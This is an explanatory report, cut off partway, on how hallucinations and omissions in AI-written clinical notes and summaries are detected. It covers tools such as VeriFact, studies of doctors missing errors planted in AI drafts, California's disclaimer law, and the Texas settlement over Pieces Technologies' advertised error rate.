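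High overall agreement also doesn't mean that VeriFact is good at finding errors, because most statements in the AI summaries were supported. If 90% of a summary's statements are supported, a program that marks every statement as supported is right 90% of the time.

For statements in the AI summaries that at least one clinician judged Not Supported, agreement among the clinicians was only 31% to 34%, about what you would get if they split two to one on nearly all of them. VeriFact was good at recognising supported statements but often labelled statements Not Supported when clinicians labelled them Not Addressed. The difference matters because a statement that contradicts the record probably needs correcting, while one that the record doesn't mention may be something the patient has just told the doctor.

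VeriFact did worse on summaries written by doctors, where agreement on single claims was 79.2% even with the two negative verdicts combined. The doctors knew things from the bedside and from other wards that the database didn't contain. The same problem would arise if a doctor added new information to an AI draft, so it makes sense to run the check before the doctor edits it.

### Links to the source and automatic removal

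Companies use claim checking in two main ways. Some link parts of a note to the source so the doctor can check them. Others remove unsupported claims before the doctor sees the draft.

Abridge, one of the largest scribe companies, advertises a feature called Linked Evidence for verifying drafts inside the hospital's record system (*Generative AI Platform for Clinical Conversations*). Penn Medicine, a health system in Philadelphia, has built a similar tool for summaries. Its *Chart Hero* describes an assistant whose answers link to the notes and scanned documents they draw on. The assistant was still in testing in January 2026.

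A link leaves the judgement to the doctor, so it helps only if someone opens it. A link to the transcript also can't reveal a mishearing. If speech recognition has turned "hydroxyzine" into "hydralazine", the note and the transcript agree, and the doctor would have to remember the conversation or listen to the recording to catch the error.

*The Science of Confabulation Elimination*, an August 2025 white paper from Abridge, describes a system that also removes claims. It looks for unsupported ones in a draft note and removes them before the clinician reads it. More than 150 health systems were using Abridge's platform in 2025, according to HLTH's *Abridge Outlines Approach to Eliminating AI Hallucinations in Clinical Notes* (2025).

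Abridge says that its technology is "6x more likely to find and fix hallucinations" than standard models. This could mean that it finds six times as many, in which case standard models find at most one in six. It could also mean that it misses a sixth as many, for example 3% instead of 18%. The figure comes from Abridge itself, so a hospital would need to test the system on its own consultations.

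Neither reading covers true statements that the system removes by mistake, such as a real penicillin allergy that the patient mentioned only indirectly. The doctor would see no sign in the draft that anything is missing.

### Results from hospitals in 2026

The best evidence from outside the companies comes from hospitals that checked summaries in daily use. Epic, the leading American supplier of electronic health records, sells IP Insights, a tool that summarises a hospital patient's record. Bodanki, Capone and colleagues at Mount Sinai evaluated it across seven hospitals and posted a preprint on medRxiv in 2026. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) reports their results.

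The researchers built a detector that splits each summary into single claims, as VeriFact does. They developed it on 30 summaries and tested it on five more, where it agreed with physicians on 96.95% of 295 claims. They then ran it on the remaining 671 summaries, where it flagged 11.79% of 40,452 claims, or about seven in a summary of 60 claims.

Five summaries are very few for testing a detector. If the pattern held for the other summaries, the true rate would be nearer 9% if all the detector's disagreements with the physicians were false alarms, and nearer 15% if they were all missed errors. Yesil Science calls the flagged claims "fabricated", which is probably too strong, since such detectors usually also flag distortions like a wrong date.

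When the tool regenerated its summaries, only 37.9% of 385 pairs of original and regenerated versions had the same meaning. A doctor who has checked one version can't assume that the next is equally sound.

Stanford's own tool, ChatEHR, lets staff ask questions about a patient's whole record. In *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*, Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026) used an adapted version of VeriFact to check 719 summaries from ChatEHR's first three months of general use. The software split each summary into short overlapping passages and, for each one, retrieved up to 200 similar passages from the record. Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged whether the record supported every fact.

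A check of ChatEHR's summaries found an average of 2.33 unsupported claims per summary, made up of 0.73 hallucinations (claims with no basis in the record) and 1.60 inaccuracies (claims that contradicted it). Half of the summaries had at most one unsupported claim, so the other half must have averaged about four. In an earlier pilot, a manual review found that most errors concerned the order of events, numbers such as laboratory values, who had done something, or the purpose of a set of tests. These errors occurred even though ChatEHR's instructions require the model to use only facts from the record.

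Stanford runs this check afterwards, on a 10% sample, to monitor quality. It doesn't warn the doctor reading the summary. Stanford was still planning links from each fact to its place in the record, and flags for uncertain output.

| Study | Text | Who judged | Unsupported statements per document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | Notes of mock consultations | Doctors | 0.4 |
| Shah and colleagues | Summaries from ChatEHR | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.3 |
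| Mount Sinai preprint | Summaries from Epic's tool | The team's detector | 7 |

The table can't be used to rank the products, because mock consultations are short and tidy compared with hospital records, the summaries differ in length, and each study defined and identified errors differently. It does suggest that a reader of a hospital record summary should expect to find an error in it, even though GPT-4, which wrote the Tortus notes, is the oldest of these systems.

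Doctors' own reports are more positive. A Stanford study by Grolleau and colleagues, summarised by the medical reference service epocrates (2026), examined AI-written hospital summaries. Physicians used the AI's text in 57% of 384 discharges, and the study concluded that the safety risk was minimal. The physicians' main concern was missing details. However, physicians can report only the errors they notice, and they misjudged even the time saved, which is easier to measure. According to TechTarget, nearly a third thought the tool saved them more than 15 minutes per summary, but the average saving was 2.9 minutes.

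In a pilot with 100 hospital admissions at NYU Langone Health in New York, senior physicians flagged more inaccuracies in summaries that started as AI drafts than in those that residents wrote themselves, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*.

### False statements already in the record

VeriFact treats everything in the record as true, so it can approve a false statement that matches the record. Suppose nobody catches the false sentence about amoxicillin, and a doctor signs the summary. A year later, another AI summary lists a rash caused by amoxicillin. VeriFact finds last year's signed summary and returns "Supported". If two clinics have copied the statement in the meantime, it finds three documents that agree, although all of them go back to one error.

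The model that writes the new summary is unlikely to flag an error in the patient's record either. HIT Consultant (2026) warns that a summariser may amplify such an error, whether a person or an earlier AI made it. The warning is based on the Mount Sinai study in which models repeated false claims from realistic hospital notes.

Correcting the error in a later note may not be enough, because the old note stays in the record and the software can still retrieve it. VeriFact shows the judge when each note was written, but its accuracy hardly changed whether the facts came with dates or in order of relevance. Chung and colleagues suspect that the judge made little use of timing. A hospital could label AI-written text in the record and have the checker trace each claim back to the earliest note that contains it. This would reveal copied claims, but not a doctor's original mistake.

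If a patient is new to the hospital and nobody has imported their old records, the checker will mark many true statements as Not Addressed.

### Why omissions mostly escape

Checking the statements in a draft against the record doesn't detect omissions, so a summary consisting of one true sentence would get a perfect score. Removing doubtful claims also raises the score, even if some of them were true and important.

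Checking only the claims in a summary can't show whether it left out anything important, and omissions are a large part of the problem. A Mayo Clinic study of five platforms for summarising records, cited by the consultancy Galen Growth, found an average error rate of about 26%, and roughly three quarters of the errors were omissions. The Mount Sinai team found that Epic's tool used only 5.8% of the available notes on average. Hospital notes repeat one another a great deal, so this doesn't prove that the summaries left out anything important.

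Splitting the source into facts and looking for each one in the draft could catch omissions, but it may also raise many false alarms, because a good summary leaves most facts out. In the Tortus study, transcripts averaged 110 sentences and notes averaged 0.64 major omissions. At those averages, a hypothetical check that caught 90% of major omissions and flagged 5% of the other sentences would raise more than nine false alarms for every major omission it caught.

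The check works better when someone decides in advance which facts matter. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025), from Stanford, clinicians list the key facts a summary should include, and several language models vote on whether each one is there. This method suits testing a system before launch. For daily use, a clinician would have to read the record and write the list for every patient, which is much of the work the summary is supposed to save.

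*Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* uses a fixed list of questions for each disease. For patients with heart failure, the software answers the questions from the record and links the key details to their sources. In a small pilot, physicians who relied on these summaries often reviewed records faster and were no less accurate. An unanswered question is easy to spot, but the list covers only what its designers expected, so a heart failure summary could still leave out a new rash or a drug that the patient takes for another condition.

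## Whether clinicians and patients notice fabricated output

Doctors who sign AI-written summaries are supposed to catch errors the software missed, as are Amazon's pharmacists and the physicians who review renewals in Utah. Several experiments test how well people do this, usually by planting errors and counting how many go unnoticed.

### Doctors editing AI-drafted replies

Many American health systems now use AI to draft replies to messages patients send their doctors online. Biro and colleagues (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2025) tested whether doctors correct mistakes in such drafts. In a simulation, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore and Washington area each reviewed 18 drafts, four of which contained errors (PcMED Project, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*).

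Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the four errors. One draft misspelled a drug name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

Each of the four errors was missed by at least 13 of the 20 doctors, and on average, doctors missed two thirds of them. Only one corrected all four. Depending on the error, 35% to 45% of the doctors sent the faulty draft without edits. Only five noticed the child's diabetic emergency. Yet 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

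These figures also show that doctors can edit a draft without correcting its errors. Seven to nine doctors sent each faulty draft unchanged, so at least four others must have edited it and still left the error in. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that doctors in live pilots used few of the AI drafts and had to edit nearly all of those before sending them. The pilot doctors may have been more careful than those in the simulation, but their edits alone don't prove it.

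The experiment included only 20 doctors, so if 13 of them miss an error, the true share of doctors who would miss it could be anywhere from about 41% to 85%. No comparison group wrote replies without AI, so we can't tell how many of these doctors would have missed the blood clot or the diabetic emergency without it. A simple lookup in a drug vocabulary would almost certainly have caught the misspelled drug name.

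### Wrong advice for doctors trained to use AI

Doctors might do better if they knew more about how language models fail. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training. The training covered what language models can do, how to write prompts, and how to evaluate output critically.

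Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and could consult advice from GPT-4o. Half received the model's original advice. For the other half, the researchers had put errors into the advice for three of the six patients. All of them could also use ordinary reference sources. Three graders who didn't know which group a physician was in scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps.

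The physicians given sound advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% interval, 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first choice of diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

The 14 points are an average over all six patients, but only three came with false advice. If the groups did equally well on the other three, the false advice lowered scores by about 28 points on the patients it accompanied. The effect was presumably larger still among physicians who read the advice, since only about 70% of participants consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

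The trial shows that trained doctors are still vulnerable, but it had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped. It also had no group without AI, so part of the 14-point difference may reflect help that the second group didn't get, rather than harm from the false advice.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. It can lead people to follow wrong advice, as when a doctor prescribes a drug because a summary wrongly lists it. It can also lead them to overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it, as when a doctor never asks about chest pain that the summary left out.

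A study can show that AI caused an error only by comparing people's decisions with and without it. Two studies made this comparison, and hard cases alone cannot explain their results. *From model failure to system harm* cites a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which systematically biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and image-based explanations gave no significant protection. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice also lowered accuracy well below what they achieved on their own.

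Experience helps clinicians notice false output, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
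|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was incorrect. The suggestions were category labels, not text from a language model. Fluent text might be more persuasive, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that tested this directly.

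Effort also affects whether people correct AI errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed labels suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong label if the correction took extra work, or if they had a favourable view of AI. In a clinic, checking one sentence of an AI summary may mean searching through years of notes.

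### Why rarer errors can be harder to catch

Biro and colleagues suggest that their doctors became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. If so, a better model could make its remaining errors harder to catch. The share of documents that reach a patient with an error in them is

r = p × (1 − d)

where p is the share of drafts with an error and d is the share of those errors that the reviewer catches. Suppose 10% of drafts contain an error and the reviewer catches 80% of them, so that 2% of documents go out with an error. A new model then cuts the error rate to 3%, but the reviewer, who now rarely finds anything wrong, catches only 30%. The share that goes out with an error is 2.1%, slightly higher than before. (These figures are invented, and nobody knows how fast d really falls.)

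Reviewers may check less because each error takes longer to find as errors become rarer, not because they are lazy. If it takes one minute to check a draft properly, a reviewer who catches every error would find one every four and a half minutes on average at the rate in Biro's experiment, where 4 of 18 drafts were faulty. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a study of AI advice in African primary care, evaluators found hallucinations in 50 of 1,469 responses, or 3.4%. At that rate, the reviewer would find one every 29 minutes. At 0.1%, it would take almost 17 hours. Few clinics would pay for that much checking, and few people could concentrate for so long.

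Planted errors in experiments are usually far more common than real errors in daily work, so the experiments may overstate how well people check. But a doctor may read more carefully when a real patient could be harmed. A clinic could measure how well its doctors check by occasionally planting an error in a draft and having the software intercept the message if the doctor tries to send it.

Some real errors are also easier to notice than others. In the African study, the system expanded "FGC" as "female genital circumcision" instead of "fair general condition", which the clinician who wrote the notes would spot at once. The system also wrongly flagged an oxygen level of 95% as abnormal. That looks reasonable unless the reader remembers that Nairobi is about 1,800 metres above sea level, where oxygen levels are normally lower.

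### Reviewers who rejected most wrong answers

Doctors don't always accept a wrong answer from AI. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 real cases from a short description and one or more images. The researchers randomly assigned them to work without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, including its mistakes. The last column below gives the share of cases in which the radiologist's diagnosis matched GPT-4's wrong one. The ranges separate wrong diagnoses that came with a correct explanation from those that came with a wrong explanation.

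| GPT-4's output | Wrong diagnoses among the 20 cases | Radiologists who gave the same wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 5 | 25% to 31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, most likely first | 7 | 63% to 80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 4 | 30% |

Radiologists rejected about 70% to 75% of the wrong answers when the AI gave a single diagnosis, but when it gave a list of five, they mostly agreed with the wrong one at the top. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list looks complete, so doctors stop considering diagnoses that aren't on it. Overall, the step-by-step version raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points compared with no AI, while the single diagnosis and the list made no significant difference.

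Step-by-step reasoning may help a doctor find where an argument goes wrong, but these results don't clearly show that it does. Radiologists rejected wrong diagnoses about as often when they got hardly any explanation as when they got step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4 also erred on different cases in each format. The seven it got wrong in the list format may have been ones that radiologists find hard too, so a radiologist who gave the same wrong diagnosis may have reached it independently.

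In the same study, when GPT-4's diagnosis was right but its step-by-step explanation was wrong, 94% of the radiologists' diagnoses still matched GPT-4's. The study did not measure whether the radiologists noticed the false explanation. In a clinical note, an invented finding next to a correct diagnosis would stay in the record and could mislead the next doctor.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports reassuring evidence from real consultations too. In this randomised trial, some patients used a chatbot called PreA before they saw a specialist. If the specialists had been copying the chatbot's assessments, their notes should have differed from those of specialists whose patients hadn't used it. A program trained to tell the two sets of notes apart did little better than chance, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. This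 makes widespread copying unlikely, but the test would probably miss a few copied errors among many notes, and it doesn't measure how many of the chatbot's errors the doctors noticed.

### Highlighting doubtful words

If people can't check everything equally carefully, software could direct them to the parts of the output most likely to be wrong. The coloured words in GSK's translation system are meant to do this, but no trial seems to have tested whether such highlighting helps clinicians catch more errors.

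The closest evidence is discouraging, but it comes from people who weren't clinicians. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) used a large experiment to compare several ways of showing a model's uncertainty. Marking individual words made people agree with the AI more often, without making them better at detecting its errors. Marking each stated relation led people to click fewer links and search the web less, apparently because they treated the marks as a replacement for checking.

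*SpanUQ* (2026) presents a method for scoring the uncertainty of each passage. It warns that readers may assume someone has checked the unmarked text, which can still include errors that the model repeats confidently every time.

### Confidence signals from other models

A signal from outside the model did better in a randomised trial. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) repeated the design of the earlier trial with 72 AI-trained physicians and a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. All the physicians could consult the model's advice on six fictional patients, and the advice for three of the patients contained serious planted errors.

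Half of the physicians also got two aids. One was ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, to give them a rough idea of what to expect from it. The other was a rating for each case, averaged from three language models of different families and shown as a number and a red, yellow or green light. Physicians with these aids scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% interval, 1.4 to 13.9) than those without them.

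If the whole gain came from the three patients with false advice, it was about 15 points for each. That is roughly half of the 28 points that physicians may have lost to false advice in the first trial, though the comparison is loose because the trials used different physicians and models. Green lights may also have helped by encouraging physicians to follow sound advice. The physicians got both aids together, so the trial can't show how much each contributed.

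The main doubt is whether planted errors are a fair test. Other models have a good chance of recognising an error that a researcher inserts into ChatGPT's answer, because they would not have written it themselves. But models trained on similar text may share ChatGPT's own errors and mark them as correct. This is still the best-supported aid discussed here, and a hospital could test it on errors its own system has made.

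### Source links

Links to sources are the most common aid, and clinicians like them. *Enhancing clinicians' trust in large language models via transparent source attribution* (2026) had 30 urologists compare ChatGPT with UroBot, a chatbot that shows a preview of the text behind each reference. The urologists rated the sources verifiable in 84% of UroBot's answers and 35% of ChatGPT's, and they trusted UroBot more. They also judged 73% of UroBot's recommendations correct, compared with 50% of ChatGPT's, so the extra trust was reasonable. But people who trust a chatbot more don't necessarily catch more of its errors, and they could catch fewer.

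In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied what doctors do when an answer with sources is wrong. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first alone and then with CORA, a retrieval system running on Llama 4 Scout. After seeing CORA's answer, they rated whether each cited text supported it and could then change their own answer.

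Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The table covers cases in which either the physician or CORA, but not both, was right at first.

| Physician's view of the citations | CORA right: physician switched to its answer | CORA wrong: physician kept the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| None supports it | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

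When physicians thought a citation supported a wrong answer, they gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. A text about the right disease can look like support without containing the fact that settles the question. With only 23 cases, the true share who kept the right answer could be anywhere from 17% to 53%. Chanda and colleagues also didn't vary the citations at random, so some physicians may have found CORA's answer convincing first and rated its sources more favorably as a result.

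The same table shows that distrust also led to errors. Physicians gave up a right answer for CORA's wrong one 17 times (15 plus 2), but they failed to adopt CORA's right answer 61 times (28 plus 33). They got 141 of these 219 decisions right, and would have got 171 right if they had followed CORA every time. Doctors in *First, do NOHARM* also left good recommendations out of their plans. So an aid that only makes doctors more suspicious could lower their accuracy, at least when the model is right more often than they are.

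*Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which explanations reduced overreliance when checking the AI's output was easier than doing the task alone. A source link should therefore make it easy to tell a false claim from a true one. A link from "takes hydralazine" to the line in the record that reads "hydroxyzine" would do this, but a link to a 30-page guideline would not.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

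A product can also make users think, for example by having them commit to an answer before it shows the AI's. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that such forced checks reduce overreliance. The physicians in Chanda's study had to answer first and then rate every source, which is more than most products would ask of a busy doctor. They still gave up most of their correct answers when a citation seemed to support a wrong one. The study had no comparison group that skipped these steps, so it is unclear whether the steps helped.

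*AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI gave either the first or the second opinion. Doctors did better in both arrangements than with conventional resources. But neither arrangement was clearly better than the AI alone, so the doctors' review added no clear benefit on average.

However, people who decide on an answer before seeing the AI's may reject good corrections along with bad ones. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic software in which suggestions helped doctors who had not yet formed a hypothesis but barely helped those who had.

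Forced checks also suit diagnosis better than documents. A radiologist can write down a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, but if a doctor had to write a discharge summary first, the AI's draft would be unnecessary. A more practical check for documents would ask the doctor to enter two or three critical facts, such as allergies and current drugs, before the draft appears. Software could then check the draft against them.

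Training is cheaper, but there is less evidence that it works. Medical schools have started to teach students about automation bias. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), for example, describes a pilot with a lecture and a practice chatbot for second-year students. A trial that randomly assigned doctors to receive training or not, then gave both groups the same planted errors, would settle whether training helps. Clinical seniority may protect people more than a short course does. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 radiology residents, AI risk estimates swayed the more senior residents much less, though the sample is too small to measure the difference precisely.

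### Disclaimers in chatbot answers

Patients who ask a chatbot for advice have no doctor to catch its errors. Many chatbots have therefore added a reminder that they are not doctors. Sharma and colleagues reported in 2025 that these disclaimers had become less common in answers to medical questions.

Later results vary widely by task. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* tested ten chatbots on 30 questions about low back pain. Disclaimers appeared in 82.8% of answers to written questions but only 28% of answers to questions with images. ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet included a disclaimer in every answer to a written question and in none of the answers about images. Patients probably need disclaimers more on answers about images, because a reading of a scan seems harder for them to judge than general advice about back pain.

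How often chatbots include cautionary statements also depends on the prompt. *Assessing large language models as assistive tools in medical consultations* tested 2024 models on Kawasaki disease, a childhood illness that inflames blood vessels, and found cautionary statements in around 70% of answers with one style of prompt. With another style, GPT-4o included them in 1.3% of answers. A single rate for "chatbots" therefore means little. The back pain results cover one topic at one point in time, so they don't contradict the decline that Sharma and colleagues found.

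Disclaimers would be most useful if they appeared mainly on risky answers. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* tested whether they did, using ten fictional eye emergencies. For DeepSeek R1, how often its answers to a case contained a disclaimer had almost no correlation with how often they were potentially harmful, so the disclaimers would have been almost useless to patients as a sign of danger.

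All these studies count disclaimers but don't measure what people do after reading one. The experiment with 2,784 people provides indirect evidence: the suggestions were labeled as AI-generated, and people still corrected fewer errors when correction took effort. Patients usually have even less to check an answer against than those reviewers did. Practical instructions, such as when to call an ambulance or how to reach a nurse, may help more than a general warning, because patients can follow them without first working out whether the answer is wrong.

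### California's exemption for reviewed messages

California Legislature's *California AB 3030* (2024) applies to health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write or speak to patients about their clinical information. Each message must carry a disclaimer that AI generated it and clear instructions for contacting a human. The law has been in force since 1 January 2025, according to BCLP's *California turns to the use of AI in healthcare*. It does not list companies that offer a general chatbot directly to the public among those it covers.

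Fox Rothschild's *Generative AI and California Health Care Facilities* (2024) explains where the disclaimer must appear. An email must have it at the top, and an online chat or video must show it throughout. An audio message must include it at the start and end. If a physician breaks the rules, the state's medical boards can act.

California's labelling requirements do not apply if a licensed or certified health professional has read and reviewed the message. The exemption gives clinics a reason to have someone check, and it spares doctors from labelling text they take responsibility for. But it is based on the assumption that review removes most of the danger. Physicians had reviewed all the faulty replies in Biro's experiment, so clinics in California could have sent them without a label. The parents of the child with diabetic ketoacidosis would have received advice about a stomach bug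 under their doctor's name, with no sign that AI had drafted it.

A law firm's post on LexBlog likewise warns that the exemption could give patients a false sense of security, and advises clinics to make sure that review doesn't become a rubber stamp. A clinic could go further than the law and label reviewed messages too, for instance as "drafted by AI and checked by Dr Lee". That would be more honest, but it might lead some patients to distrust good advice, and the label wouldn't show whether Dr Lee had read the message carefully or only glanced at it.

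## Promised error rates: the Pieces settlement in Texas and statistical guarantees

Since doctors miss many of the errors in AI-written text, a hospital has good reason to ask the vendor how often those errors occur. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarises hospital patients' records, advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, said the company's figures were probably wrong, which the company denied.

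### What Pieces advertised

A year earlier, Pieces Technologies (2023) announced that its software had written a million summaries for more than 72,000 patients within seven months, with a severe hallucination rate below 0.1%. It said that it guaranteed its low rate by contract. The 0.1% figure is a hundred times the rate in the company's later advertising, which was 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000. A line at the top of the announcement gives the rate as "<.001", which is 0.1% if read as a fraction but 0.001% if someone adds a percent sign.

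There is no evidence that the later figure arose this way. The chief executive said in 2023 that the error rate was falling rapidly and on track to drop below one in a million, so the software may simply have improved.

Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that at least four major Texas hospitals used Pieces' product. Paxton's office concluded that the company's metrics were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals. Pieces replied that it had stated its error rate accurately. It also told the HIPAA Journal, in *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*, that the agreement doesn't mention the safety of its products and that there is no industry-wide scale for the severity of such errors.

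Outsiders can't easily judge who was right. The company says it gave investigators an interview and extensive documents, including its calculations. The attorney general's office didn't respond when Healthcare Dive asked how it had investigated.

### What the company agreed to

The two sides signed an assurance of voluntary compliance, a written promise that a Texas court must approve under the state's Business and Commerce Code. Pieces paid no penalty, although the consumer protection law allows up to $10,000 per violation, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024).

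If Pieces advertises an accuracy figure, the settlement requires it to disclose clearly what the figure means or have an outside auditor substantiate it (Singer, Hutnik and colleagues, 2024, *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*). Healthcare Dive adds that the disclosure must cover how the company calculated the figure. Pieces must also tell customers about known risks, misuses that make errors more likely, and anything else they need in order to watch for patterns of inaccuracy.

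Another term requires Pieces to disclose financial arrangements with anyone who endorses its products. This matters because customers can also be investors. About a week before the settlement, the company announced $25 million in funding, with two health systems among the prominent participants.

None of these terms sets a maximum error rate or a minimum number of summaries to review. Pieces could keep advertising a rate of 1 in 100,000 if it explained the figure and could substantiate it.

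The assurance lasts five years, until 2029, but Pieces could ask the state to rescind it after one year. Smarter Technologies acquired the company in September 2025 and sells its software as SmarterNotes. By the time of the acquisition, the software had produced more than 10 million clinical documents.

### How many summaries it would take

By the rule of three, to show with 95% confidence that its severe error rate is below 1 in 100,000, a company needs about 300,000 independent summaries with no severe errors. If reviewers find one, it needs about 474,000 summaries, and if they find two, about 630,000. Supporting the 2023 claim of 0.1% would have required only 3,000 summaries.

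Reading that many summaries by hand is hardly possible. Clinical Trials Arena reports that in a study by the University of Massachusetts Amherst and the company Mendel, a trained clinician needed 92 minutes on average to label one AI summary. At that speed, 300,000 summaries would take one person 460,000 hours, or about 230 years of full-time work.

The summaries also have to be independent, and many of Pieces' aren't. A million summaries for 72,000 patients is about 14 each, and summaries of the same patient tend to share errors. If the company had reviewed one random summary for each patient and found no severe errors, the upper bound on the severe error rate would have been 1 in 24,000, more than four times the advertised rate.

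The software also changes. In the company's 2023 announcement, a hospital executive praised Pieces for repeatedly adapting the AI in response to feedback. Strictly speaking, the count restarts after a major change, because a record of 300,000 clean summaries applies to the version that produced them.

Most published tests are far too small to support a figure like this. In Stanford University (2026), physicians gave feedback on 100 summaries written with the university's own tool, MedAgentBrief, and none reported severe harm. The upper bound on the rate of severe harm is therefore 3%, which is 3,000 times the rate that Pieces advertised. Even if Stanford's tool were better than Pieces', 100 summaries would be too few to show it.

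### What counts as severe

The Stanford results also show how much an error rate depends on how errors are defined. Physicians found omissions in 25% of the summaries, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%. They rated one summary as likely to cause moderate harm and none as likely to cause severe harm. A vendor could truthfully use any of these figures as its headline error rate.

In the summary rated moderate, the patient had switched from intravenous to oral antibiotics. The summary omitted that the treatment course was already complete and that the oral drug was meant to prevent infection because of an unrelated condition, so a doctor could have mistaken prevention for unfinished treatment. Independent reviewers later decided that the summary posed no risk, so even the one moderate rating depends on the reviewer. The error was also an omission, which a "hallucination rate" would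 exclude no matter how much harm it caused.

Companies define the worst category of error differently. Tortus calls an error major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. Abridge calls an unsupported claim major if most clinicians would agree that it would probably worsen care or has a non-trivial chance of causing substantial harm. *First, do NOHARM* counts an error as severe only when all three of its physicians rate it severe.

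The voting rule alone can more than halve the rate. If each physician has a 70% chance of calling an error severe, and they judge independently, at least two of the three will call it severe 78% of the time, but all three will do so 34% of the time.

### Out of how many, and who was looking

The settlement quotes the rate "1 per 100,000" without a unit. The 2023 announcement set a target of one in a million per summary, so "per summary" is the natural reading. But companies and researchers also count errors per sentence or per patient. In the Tortus test, the 84 major hallucinations amounted to 0.65% of sentences, or 19 per 100 notes.

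The table shows the errors that the advertised rate would allow in the 5.4 million summaries Pieces had produced by September 2024. It assumes 14 summaries per patient, as in 2023, and 30 statements per summary. The last column assumes that the company's reviewers detect only 40% of severe errors, an invented figure.

| Meaning of "1 in 100,000" | Severe errors if reviewers detect all of them | Severe errors if reviewers detect 40% |
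|---|---|---|
| Per patient | 4 | 10 |
| Per summary | 54 | 135 |
| Per statement | 1,620 | 4,050 |

Detection matters because of how Pieces counted hallucinations. A spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that the company picks summaries at random and has a second AI compare them with the medical record. If that AI suspects a severe hallucination, a physician reviews the summary and corrects any error. By this description, no physician reads the summaries that the second AI does not flag.

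This design makes a large review affordable. If the second AI flagged 1% of 300,000 summaries, physicians would have to read 3,000, which at 92 minutes each is about 4,600 hours. A company could pay for that, so the advertised rate isn't absurd on its face. But the result then depends on how many severe errors the second AI catches. If p is the rate the company wants to prove and s the share of severe errors that the whole process detects, the number of summaries without a detected error has to be at least

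n = 3 / (p × s)

If the second AI flags half of the severe errors and physicians recognise 80% of those, s is 0.4 and n rises from 300,000 to 750,000. If the second AI cannot detect some type of error, no sample is large enough to reveal it. Reading a few thousand of the summaries that the second AI passed wouldn't help much either, because at these rates they would probably contain no severe errors. The company could plant errors to estimate s, though these may be easier to detect than the errors the software makes.

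### Starting from the error rate

Pieces built its software and then estimated how often it went wrong. Conformal prediction works the other way round. The builder chooses a tolerable error rate, and the software deletes doubtful statements until the output meets it. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, applied the method to text from language models. It has five steps:

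1. Collect n answers from the model, split them into single claims, and have people label each claim true or false. These are the calibration answers.
2. Have software give each claim a confidence score.
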